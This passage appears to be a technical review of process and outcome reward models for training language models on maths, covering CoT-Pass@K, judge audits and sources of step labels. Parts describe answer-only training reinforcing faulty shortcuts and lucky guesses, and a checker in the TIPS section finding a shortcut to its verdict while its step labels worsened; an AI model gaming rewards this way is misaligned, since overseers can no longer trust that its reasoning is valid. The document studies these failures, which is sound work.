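The process reward model did best on every exam. The outcome reward model did worse than a simple majority vote on all three AP exams, so its training on competition maths transferred poorly. Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

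These results show that a checker trained on steps is better at finding right answers in a large pool of solutions. They don't show that the chosen solutions were better reasoned, because the researchers scored only the final answer. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Such training would push the model towards whatever the checker overrates, and this checker did make mistakes. In one example, it accepted a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10.

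### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with rewards for correct final answers. The trained models did better with one try at each question, but with many tries the original models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only helps a model find, in fewer tries, solutions it could already produce.

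Wen, Liu and colleagues objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026, first posted in June 2025) that many of the original models' successes were lucky. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ outputs has the right answer. Answers in AIME, the American mathematics competition they used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

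Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an output only if its answer and its reasoning are both right. Suppose a model writes $G$ outputs to a question, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ have the right answer and valid reasoning. Then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that none of the $K$ outputs drawn from the $G$ is a success. If three of ten outputs have the right answer but only one of those three has valid reasoning, Pass@5 is 0.92 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

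Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem that answer rewards favour valid reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that one of these gets the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an output with invalid reasoning. The average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. With a large group of outputs to the same question, the average advantages under group-relative training are

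$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, valid chains score above the group's average and invalid ones below it, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

The theorem assumes that $\alpha > \beta$, which Wen and colleagues call the "Logic Prior". They justify it by saying that pretraining has already taught the model a good deal of knowledge and logic. The assumption is mild, because a chain in which every step is valid and supports the answer will nearly always end in the right answer, so $\alpha$ is close to 1. The value of $\beta$ varies, and the next table shows how much this matters if a fifth of the outputs are valid and $\alpha$ is exactly 1.

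| How often invalid reasoning gets the right answer | Average advantage, valid | Average advantage, invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (open answer) | +1.95 | −0.49 |
| 25% (guessing among four options) | +1.22 | −0.31 |
| 47.5% (four options, some of them weak) | +0.85 | −0.21 |
| 90% (a shortcut that usually works) | +0.29 | −0.07 |

In every row, valid reasoning gets a higher answer reward than the average invalid chain, but the gap shrinks as invalid chains reach the correct answer more often. An invalid chain that reaches the correct answer by luck still gets the same reward as valid reasoning.

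### Where the theorem gives little protection

Treating all invalid reasoning as one class hides the fact that training can make some kinds of it more common. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are valid and always right, 30% use a faulty shortcut that is right 80% of the time, and 50% are nonsense that is right 2% of the time. The average advantage of invalid chains is −0.28, which is negative, as the theorem requires. But the shortcut by itself has an advantage of +0.70, because it is right far more often than the nonsense, so training makes it more common.

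Further training can correct this. Once the model stops producing nonsense, the shortcut is compared only with valid reasoning, and its advantage turns negative. This won't happen if the shortcut always gives the right answer on the training questions. For example, a model that cancels shared digits, such as the sixes in 16/64, would not unlearn the method from any amount of answer-only training on the four fractions where it works.

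The proof applies to any feature of an output that correlates with right answers, not just valid reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) use the same argument to explain why chains of thought get longer during training. Longer chains are right more often, so the reward favours length. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be why models overthink simple problems.

Real groups are also much smaller than the theorem assumes. If 1% of outputs are valid, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no valid output. Any rewards in those groups go to flawed reasoning, and a single lucky guess gets the same large advantage as any other rare success.

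Lucky guesses are most common in multiple choice, but Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that they also affect supposedly open questions. They sorted about 7,400 training problems from MATH by the form of their answers and found that 56% had answers from a limited set. Nearly half of all the answers were whole numbers between −100 and 100. But by their figures, a random guess at the right kind of answer would succeed on only about 1.5% of the problems overall, though a model that has learned which numbers are common as answers would do better.

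Wang and colleagues' remedy gives every correct output the same advantage, however rare it is in its group. They trained a model with half a billion parameters this way. It averaged 43.1% accuracy on four benchmarks with limited answers, against 38.5% with ordinary group-relative training. On four open-answer benchmarks, the averages were almost equal. These results fit the idea that lucky guesses were doing harm, but the team measured only answers. DAPO, an existing variant of group-relative training, also did nearly as well on the limited-answer benchmarks, at 42.8%.

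Answer rewards can also improve reasoning only up to a point. When every output in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero and training on that question stops, even if some of the reasoning is flawed. Wen and colleagues observed this when they repeated the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. After 400 training steps, the model got nearly every answer right on many of the training questions. On the median such question, only about 70% of the right answers had valid reasoning.

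### What Wen and colleagues measured

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on 17,000 maths problems with answer rewards. Because they had a huge number of solutions to assess, they used another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning. They ran it three times on each solution to check for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. They reported results under three rules, which required approval in at least one check, at least two, or all three.

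The original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 tries. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the original model's training data ended.

For example, the original model was asked about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. It concluded that the rhombus was a square because its diagonals cross at right angles in the middle, and it went on from there to the right answer. The judge rejected this solution because a rhombus need not be a square.

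The result didn't hold everywhere. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the original model could already solve most problems with valid reasoning, given enough tries. Training didn't improve results on Minerva, which has many physics problems, perhaps because the training questions were all maths with whole-number answers. Wen and colleagues also looked at a model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one before its answer-only training. On AIME, the answer-only training improved the model's first try but made little difference over many tries, even on CoT-Pass@K.

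Valid reasoning became more common early in the DAPO run on both easy and hard training questions, as the theorem predicts. It also improved on AIME 2024 within the first 20 training steps. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover such unseen questions, so the evidence for this second improvement is purely empirical.

To check the improvement without the judge, they fine-tuned the original model on chains of thought from different stages of training. Chains from later stages produced better models, and with chains from the end of training, fine-tuning alone nearly matched the trained model's first-try accuracy.

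This is weaker evidence about validity than it seems, because even the chains that the judge had rejected became better teaching material as training went on. Similarly, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports, from 48,000 chains of thought on maths problems, that models trained only on chains with wrong answers gained almost as much as models trained on chains with right answers. Most of what models learn from fine-tuning on these chains doesn't seem to depend on the chains being correct.

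### Does the judge check the reasoning?

The main result therefore depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and argued that repeated readings reduce its mistakes. If the judge wrongly approves 20% of flawed chains, it would approve fewer than 1% of them in all three of three independent readings. But the same model does all three readings, so if it can't detect a certain kind of error, it will probably miss that error each time.

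In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge by planting errors. They took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two newer Qwen models, and made four altered copies of each. Three judges then read every version three times, using the original instructions with small additions. The table gives the percentage of solutions approved in a majority of readings.

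| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Judge used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number altered in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer altered | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer altered everywhere it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge. The two larger judges did penalize a wrong final answer, but less so when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mostly check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. The judge from the original study approved most of the wrong answers as well. This doesn't affect CoT-Pass@K directly, since the answer key removes wrong answers first, but it suggests the judge may be poor at finding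 mistakes.

Some of the planted errors were probably too mild to count as bad reasoning. A single wrong digit in a long chain of thought can look like a typo, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps used the altered numbers. Reasoning models also recheck their work at length, so deleting the last quarter of a chain may sometimes leave a complete argument. I think the audit is strong evidence that the judges miss small errors, but weaker evidence that they would miss something like the rhombus mistake.

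The judges do reject many solutions from older models. Among solutions to competition problems that reached the correct answer, Qwen3.6 approved about 62% of those from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, and about 95% of those from newer models. The gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The original finding about Qwen2.5-32B may therefore stand, but for newer models CoT-Pass@K adds little to Pass@K.

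Newer models may reason better, which would shrink the gap. The measure is also lenient when $K$ is large, because one approved solution is enough. If the judge rejects a third of a model's 40 right answers to a question, the question still counts as solved. The share of right answers with valid reasoning doesn't have this problem, although measuring it still requires a reliable judge.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) doesn't use a judge. It agrees that Pass@K rewards guessing when $K$ is large, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the outputs are correct. A model that gets two answers right in 100 tries passes on Pass@100 but fails if the threshold is 10%. This removes lucky guesses, but it can't detect a faulty method that usually produces the right answer.

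### Other evidence from 2026

Answer-only training on questions with images has given a less encouraging result. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether Qwen's reasoning led to the answer it gave. In one failure, the reasoning arrived at −11, but Qwen then gave the correct answer, 10.

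Training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions with both a right answer and consistent reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. The proportion of right answers with inconsistent reasoning therefore grew from about 3% to about 12%. When Jia and colleagues added a reward for better reasoning among the correct outputs, accuracy rose to 55.9% and the share with both rose to 54.7%.

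This shows that answer rewards can raise accuracy without producing more answers that the reasoning supports. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes read an answer off the image directly. Its success then depends little on what it writes, which makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nearly equal. The result doesn't refute the theorem, which covers the training questions, not benchmarks. Consistency is also a narrower property than validity, since reasoning can be wrong and still agree with the answer.

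Researchers also still disagree about whether answer-only training helps when a model gets many tries at a problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this training can make a model stop producing rare correct solutions to questions at the edge of its ability. The trained model then does better on its first try but solves fewer problems over many tries. Even so, its reasoning could be valid more often on average, because it may lose only a few solutions that it used to find occasionally.

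*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines a small model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. It concludes that answer-only training changes what the model writes but leaves those representations largely unchanged. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the written steps affect the answer.

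## Where step labels come from and how accurate step checkers are

People labelled the 800,000 steps of PRM800K by hand. Few teams can afford to repeat that for every subject and new generation of models, so most later research has looked for cheaper labels. The cheaper methods don't all measure the same thing, because "correct step" has two meanings.

A step is valid if it is true and justified by the steps before it, and promising if a model continuing from it is likely to reach the right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but promising, because almost any continuation will end in the correct answer, 1/4. The opening step of a hard proof may be valid but unpromising, because the model can't finish the proof. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "process reward model" for a model that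 judges whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that predicts eventual success a "value model". Other papers use "process reward model" for both.

### Steps after the first error

Suppose a solution has five steps. Step 2 contains an arithmetic slip, step 3 uses the wrong number, step 4 is a true statement that doesn't depend on it, and step 5 combines everything. The usual convention marks steps 2 to 5 as wrong. This saves labour. It also avoids having to judge the steps after a mistake, when, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, it can be unclear what "correct" means. Zhang and colleagues went further and deleted the steps after the first error from their training data.

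The convention loses information. Step 4 gets the same label as the slip, and a solution with one slip looks the same as one with four separate mistakes. The convention suits reasoning models particularly badly because they often notice an error and go back, and the step that repairs the error is also counted as wrong because it comes later.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checkers, instead counts a step as wrong only if it contains a mistake or derives from one, so step 4 would pass. Step 3 would still fail, although many exam graders would give it credit for correct working from a wrong number.

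### How researchers score a checker

Most of the results below use *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 human-labelled solutions to maths problems. The problems range from school maths (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the checker locates the error and the share of sound solutions it passes. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two. A checker that passes every solution has an F1 of zero because it locates no errors. One that locates the error in 22.3% of flawed solutions and passes 95.4% of sound ones has an F1 of 36.1.

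The labels also show how common false positives were in solutions from 2024 models. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Every model that wrote the solutions made more of these errors on harder problems, and none was much worse than the rest.

### Continuing from each step

The most common automatic method needs a problem, its reference answer, a solution to label and a model to continue from it. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced it for maths. For each step, the model sees the solution up to that point and writes $N$ continuations. A program compares their final answers with the reference and records $c_i = 1$ for a match and 0 otherwise. The step then gets one of two labels:

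$$l_t^{\text{hard}} = \max(c_1, \dots, c_N), \qquad l_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. If none do, both are 0. On 160 steps that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic labels were right 86% of the time.

Both labels are based on whether the model reaches the right answer after a step. One way they can go wrong is by passing a wrong step because the model later recovers from it. Suppose that after a certain error the model still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, by noticing the mistake or by luck. The wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, the chance of that is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, and with 64 it rises to 99.9%. *Math-Shepherd* reports this kind of false positive when the number of continuations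 grows.

A valid step can get a 0 if the model is too weak to finish the solution from it. If the model reaches the right answer from a valid step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases. On a problem far beyond the model's ability, every step gets a 0, including the valid ones. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, summarise the two problems by saying that hard labels overestimate a step's prospects and soft labels underestimate them.

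The method would be almost useless on multiple-choice questions, because eight guesses usually include the right letter, so nearly every step would get a hard label of 1.

Even on open questions, the method tends to accept the same wrong steps that a check of the final answer misses. If a solution contains a wrong step but still ends in the right answer (a false positive), the model has already recovered from that step once and will probably do so again in some of the continuations.

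Zhang and colleagues tested how many of eight continuations must succeed before a step counts as correct. The best threshold was one, and results got worse as they raised it. This suggests that a stricter threshold mostly rejects sound steps from which the model often fails to reach the right answer.

Continuation sampling also takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the error by binary search. It first samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any succeed, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none do, it searches the first half.

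In the paper's example, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, half of those from step 6 succeed, and none of those from step 7 do, so step 7 is the first error. In an eight-step solution, finding the first error this way takes three rounds of sampling instead of eight. With $k$ continuations per round and $M$ steps, the number of continuations falls from about $kM$ to about $k \log M$.

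The search assumes that no continuation recovers from an error and that some continuation succeeds from every correct step. A single exception can make it mark the wrong step. For example, if the real error is in step 3 but one continuation from step 4 reaches the right answer, the search treats the first four steps as correct, from then on searches only the second half, and marks a later step as the error.

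OmegaPRM stores its continuations in a tree so that it can reuse them, and gives priority to searching wrong solutions that branch off from a promising point. Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million labels this way. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the resulting checker was used to weight a vote among sampled solutions. This gain is weak evidence of how well the checker finds errors, because it measures only final answers and voting by itself usually helps too.

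### Asking a model to judge the steps

A simpler method is to give a language model the problem and the solution and ask it to judge each step. This needs no answer key, and the model can reject a flawed step even if it leads to the right answer. The model can also miss an error, or misread a correct step and reject it.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared sources of labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions by continuation sampling and with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained a process reward model on each set. They also trained models on the labels from *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K. The table gives each checker's F1 on ProcessBench, then its average accuracy on seven benchmarks when it picked one of eight solutions.

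| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K (F1) | Omni-MATH (F1) | All four subsets (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation sampling, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuation sampling, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

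The step checker trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although its dataset was the smallest. It was the best even on olympiad problems, though the annotators had seen only problems from MATH. Continuation sampling worked well on school problems but badly on hard ones, where models often fail to reach the right answer even from correct steps.

The last column almost reverses the order. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so a checker can lose points for rightly rejecting faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The differences are also small, and none of the four checkers beat a plain majority vote, which got 66.2%. In a similar comparison by Gadetsky and colleagues, ten checkers' averages over three benchmarks all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so best-of-8 barely distinguishes between checkers.

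The difference is clearest on solutions that have a correct answer but a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 of these for Omni-MATH problems. The checker trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%.

Several published checkers had in effect become outcome reward models. For four of them, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Checkers trained by continuation sampling also need their scores combined differently from those trained on human or judge labels. If a solution has a 0.5 chance of success after each of four steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.06, even though the chance is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score works better for checkers trained by continuation sampling, while the product or the minimum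 works better for those trained on human or judge labels.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if continuation sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this consensus filter. A checker trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the labels from continuation sampling. The two methods probably complement each other because they make different mistakes. The judge can reject a step that the model recovers from, and continuations can expose an error that the judge missed. The filter may also remove many subtle errors, since the methods are most likely to disagree about those.

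Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to about three million solutions, kept 1.5 million, and trained and released two checkers. The 7-billion-parameter checker reached an F1 of 73.5 and located 56.0% of the errors in the 259 false positives. The 72-billion-parameter checker reached an F1 of 78.3 and located 64.5% of the errors.

Judging each step several times also makes the labels more accurate. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a judge read each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the judge's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single reading. A checker trained on the majority-vote labels reached an F1 score of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single-reading labels.

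Another version showed the judge the reference answer, and the resulting checker did slightly worse, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biases the judge. It begins to repeat the errors of outcome supervision, approving flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues showed how to get step scores from labels on whole solutions. Their outcome reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a solution $y$ depends on how much more likely it finds the text than an unchanged reference model does:

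$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. The constant $\beta$ sets the score's scale. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. The sum of the terms through the end of step $t$ is $q_t$, the score for the solution so far, and $q_t - q_{t-1}$ is the score of step $t$ alone.

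These partial sums have a precise meaning. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations from step $t$. For a large $\beta$ this approaches the ordinary average of the outcome scores, which corresponds to the soft label. For a small $\beta$ it approaches the maximum, which corresponds to the hard label. If three of eight continuations scored 1 and the rest 0, $q_t$ would lie between 0.375 and 1. It would be 0.61 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.95 for $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used.

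The method therefore estimates the same thing as continuation sampling, but without generating continuations. Yuan and colleagues calculate that *Math-Shepherd*'s procedure takes at least 40 times as much computation as the best version of their method. That version was also slightly better at choosing solutions to MATH problems, with an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for *Math-Shepherd*. Further training on step labels from continuation sampling brought no improvement.

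The scores measure promise, so we would expect them to locate errors poorly, and later tests confirm this. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, retrained the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 197,000 solutions. It reached an F1 of 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same model reached 63.8 with no extra training when asked to judge the steps.

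### Training a checker that writes out its checks

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, also uses only outcome labels, but its checker writes a chain of thought about the solution, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, whatever the step labels are. But group-relative training reinforces every token of a successful output, including the checks and the step labels, so careful checking becomes more common if it leads to better verdicts.

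They support this with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome label, $Z$ the checker's chain of thought, $R$ what the model has worked out internally before it starts writing, and $P_e$ the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much information the chain of thought contains about the steps, in bits. On the right, $H$ measures remaining uncertainty, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before the model writes anything (1 bit), 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong (0.47 bits), and knowing the true step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Then the chain of thought must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

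This guarantee is weak. The outcome is a single yes or no, so the right side can never exceed one bit. One bit is enough to tell whether a solution contains an error, but usually not where the error is. The evidence that TIPS learns to locate errors comes from the experiments.

Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7, and raised the score of the version built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. Larger commercial models that Fan and colleagues prompted without training scored 79.4 (GPT-5.4) and 79.3 (Claude Opus 4.7), although o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 87.9. The improvement depended on the checker writing out its reasoning, since training raised its F1 by 13.9 points with reasoning but only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone.

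TIPS can still fail in the way one would expect from outcome rewards. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts quickly became more accurate, while the step labels improved and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think the model had found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong. Gains were smaller when the checker judged agents that use tools, between 2.5 and 5.4 points on average, because an agent can fail by leaving something out without any step being clearly wrong. Also, if the outcome labels come from an answer key, a checker gets no reward for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that has the right answer.

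### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor reference answers. They put a plus or a minus after each step and measure how likely a language model considers those marks. For the claim that the first error is at step $j$, every earlier step gets a plus and step $j$ gets a minus:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For a solution without errors, all the steps get a plus and the first term drops out. Suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three successive steps. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is then 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22, so the best guess is that the first error is at step 3.

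An improved version scores several solutions together, so the model's input includes the earlier solutions and their marks when it scores the next one. The checker is trained to choose error positions that make the joint score high. Without a correction, the score could be high just because every solution had its error in the same place.

This raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ProcessBench from about 37, when the model judged each solution separately, to about 48. That is still well below the best checkers trained with labels. The method is also limited because its only source of information is the model's own judgments. If the model consistently mistakes a certain kind of error for valid reasoning, scoring solutions together probably won't reveal it. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a checker can be useful without locating errors well, and their checker did about as well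 as supervised ones at choosing answers.

Step labels still help checkers locate errors. In experiments from September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen checker trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall ProcessBench result, and that a checker trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

### Labels from a proof assistant

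All of these automatic labels depend on a final answer or on a model's judgment. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean can't read ordinary prose, so a model writes each step twice, once as a sentence and once as Lean code. For example, the sentence might state that $a+b+c$ is positive because $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, and the code would prove the same thing. If the code fails, the sentence is labeled "incorrect".

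The researchers started with about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly competition problems and inequalities. A Claude model, usually Sonnet 5, made one attempt to prove each. The researchers wanted its mistakes, so they didn't show it Lean's response, which would have led it to repair them or give up. They also never asked it to make mistakes, so every error comes from a real attempt at a proof.

Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later steps count as incorrect. But Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is fine, for instance because a command is in the wrong form. A second call to a model therefore uses Lean's error message to determine whether the mathematics or the code is at fault. If only the syntax is wrong, the model gets one attempt to repair the code. If the code compiles, the model checks whether the prose describes the same argument.

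To audit the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. A second audit covered 30 failing steps of each type. Some types concern the formal code, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. Opus 5 rated between 77% and 93% of those steps as sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of that kind, about a third of the incorrect proofs.

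The final dataset has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 step labels. Many of the "incorrect" labels are still doubtful. Opus 5 checked 30 steps flagged for the two most common types of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities, and considered 13 of them sound. These two types make up roughly half of the remaining incorrect proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the 13 are valid steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons and which the second model misclassified. Opus 5 makes mistakes too, but its audit suggests that a "correct" label from this method is much more reliable than an "incorrect" one.

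The checker reads only the prose. Like the TIPS checker, it writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict, but here the reward covers the step labels as well. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that it labels correct, $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, $v$ the true verdict and $\hat{v}$ its own. Then

$$r = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,v$$

In a six-step proof whose last two steps are incorrect, a checker that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0.5$. Its verdict is right, so its reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A checker that flags every step has $R_c = 0$ and gets only the 0.3 for the verdict, and one that flags nothing gets 0. Because the step reward multiplies $R_c$ by $R_i$, a checker can't earn it on such a proof by giving every step the same label.

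### The best checkers in late 2026

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on this data and compared it with the same model trained equally long on PRM800K's human labels, and with a third version trained to solve problems for a final-answer reward. They also prompted four commercial models to do the checking. They used five benchmarks:

- LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs from the same procedure as the training data. A proof counts only if the checker labels every step correctly.
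- *Hard2Verify* has solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions.
- ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first error in fairly short solutions, scored by F1.
- PRMBench tests for particular weaknesses of process reward models. The score is the share of 6,216 cases in which the checker finds the first error.
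- IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker decides whether each proof is completely correct, and the score is again balanced accuracy.

| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
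| Qwen3-4B, trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

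Training the small model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it a better checker. Training on Lean's labels beat training on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The difference may come from the solutions rather than the labels, because the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K are short and three of the benchmarks consist largely of long or difficult arguments. Separating the two effects would require training on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have not done.

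On ProcessBench, training on the human labels gave a score about eight points higher. ProcessBench's solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and it also defines errors differently from LeanPRM. LeanPRM counts a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues believe these differing definitions explain most of the difference in scores. In a longer training run, their checker increasingly flagged steps earlier than the human annotators had, which is consistent with that explanation, but they haven't checked whether those steps were unjustified.

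The small model comes close to the commercial ones only on LeanPRM-Bench and PRMBench. On LeanPRM-Bench it has the advantage of having learned the labelling rules. All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the benchmark's 200 proofs, but some of these cases are a matter of convention. For example, one proof contains 19 true statements and stops before its conclusion. Its last step, which only defines $S$ as a sum, counts as incorrect because the proof is unfinished.

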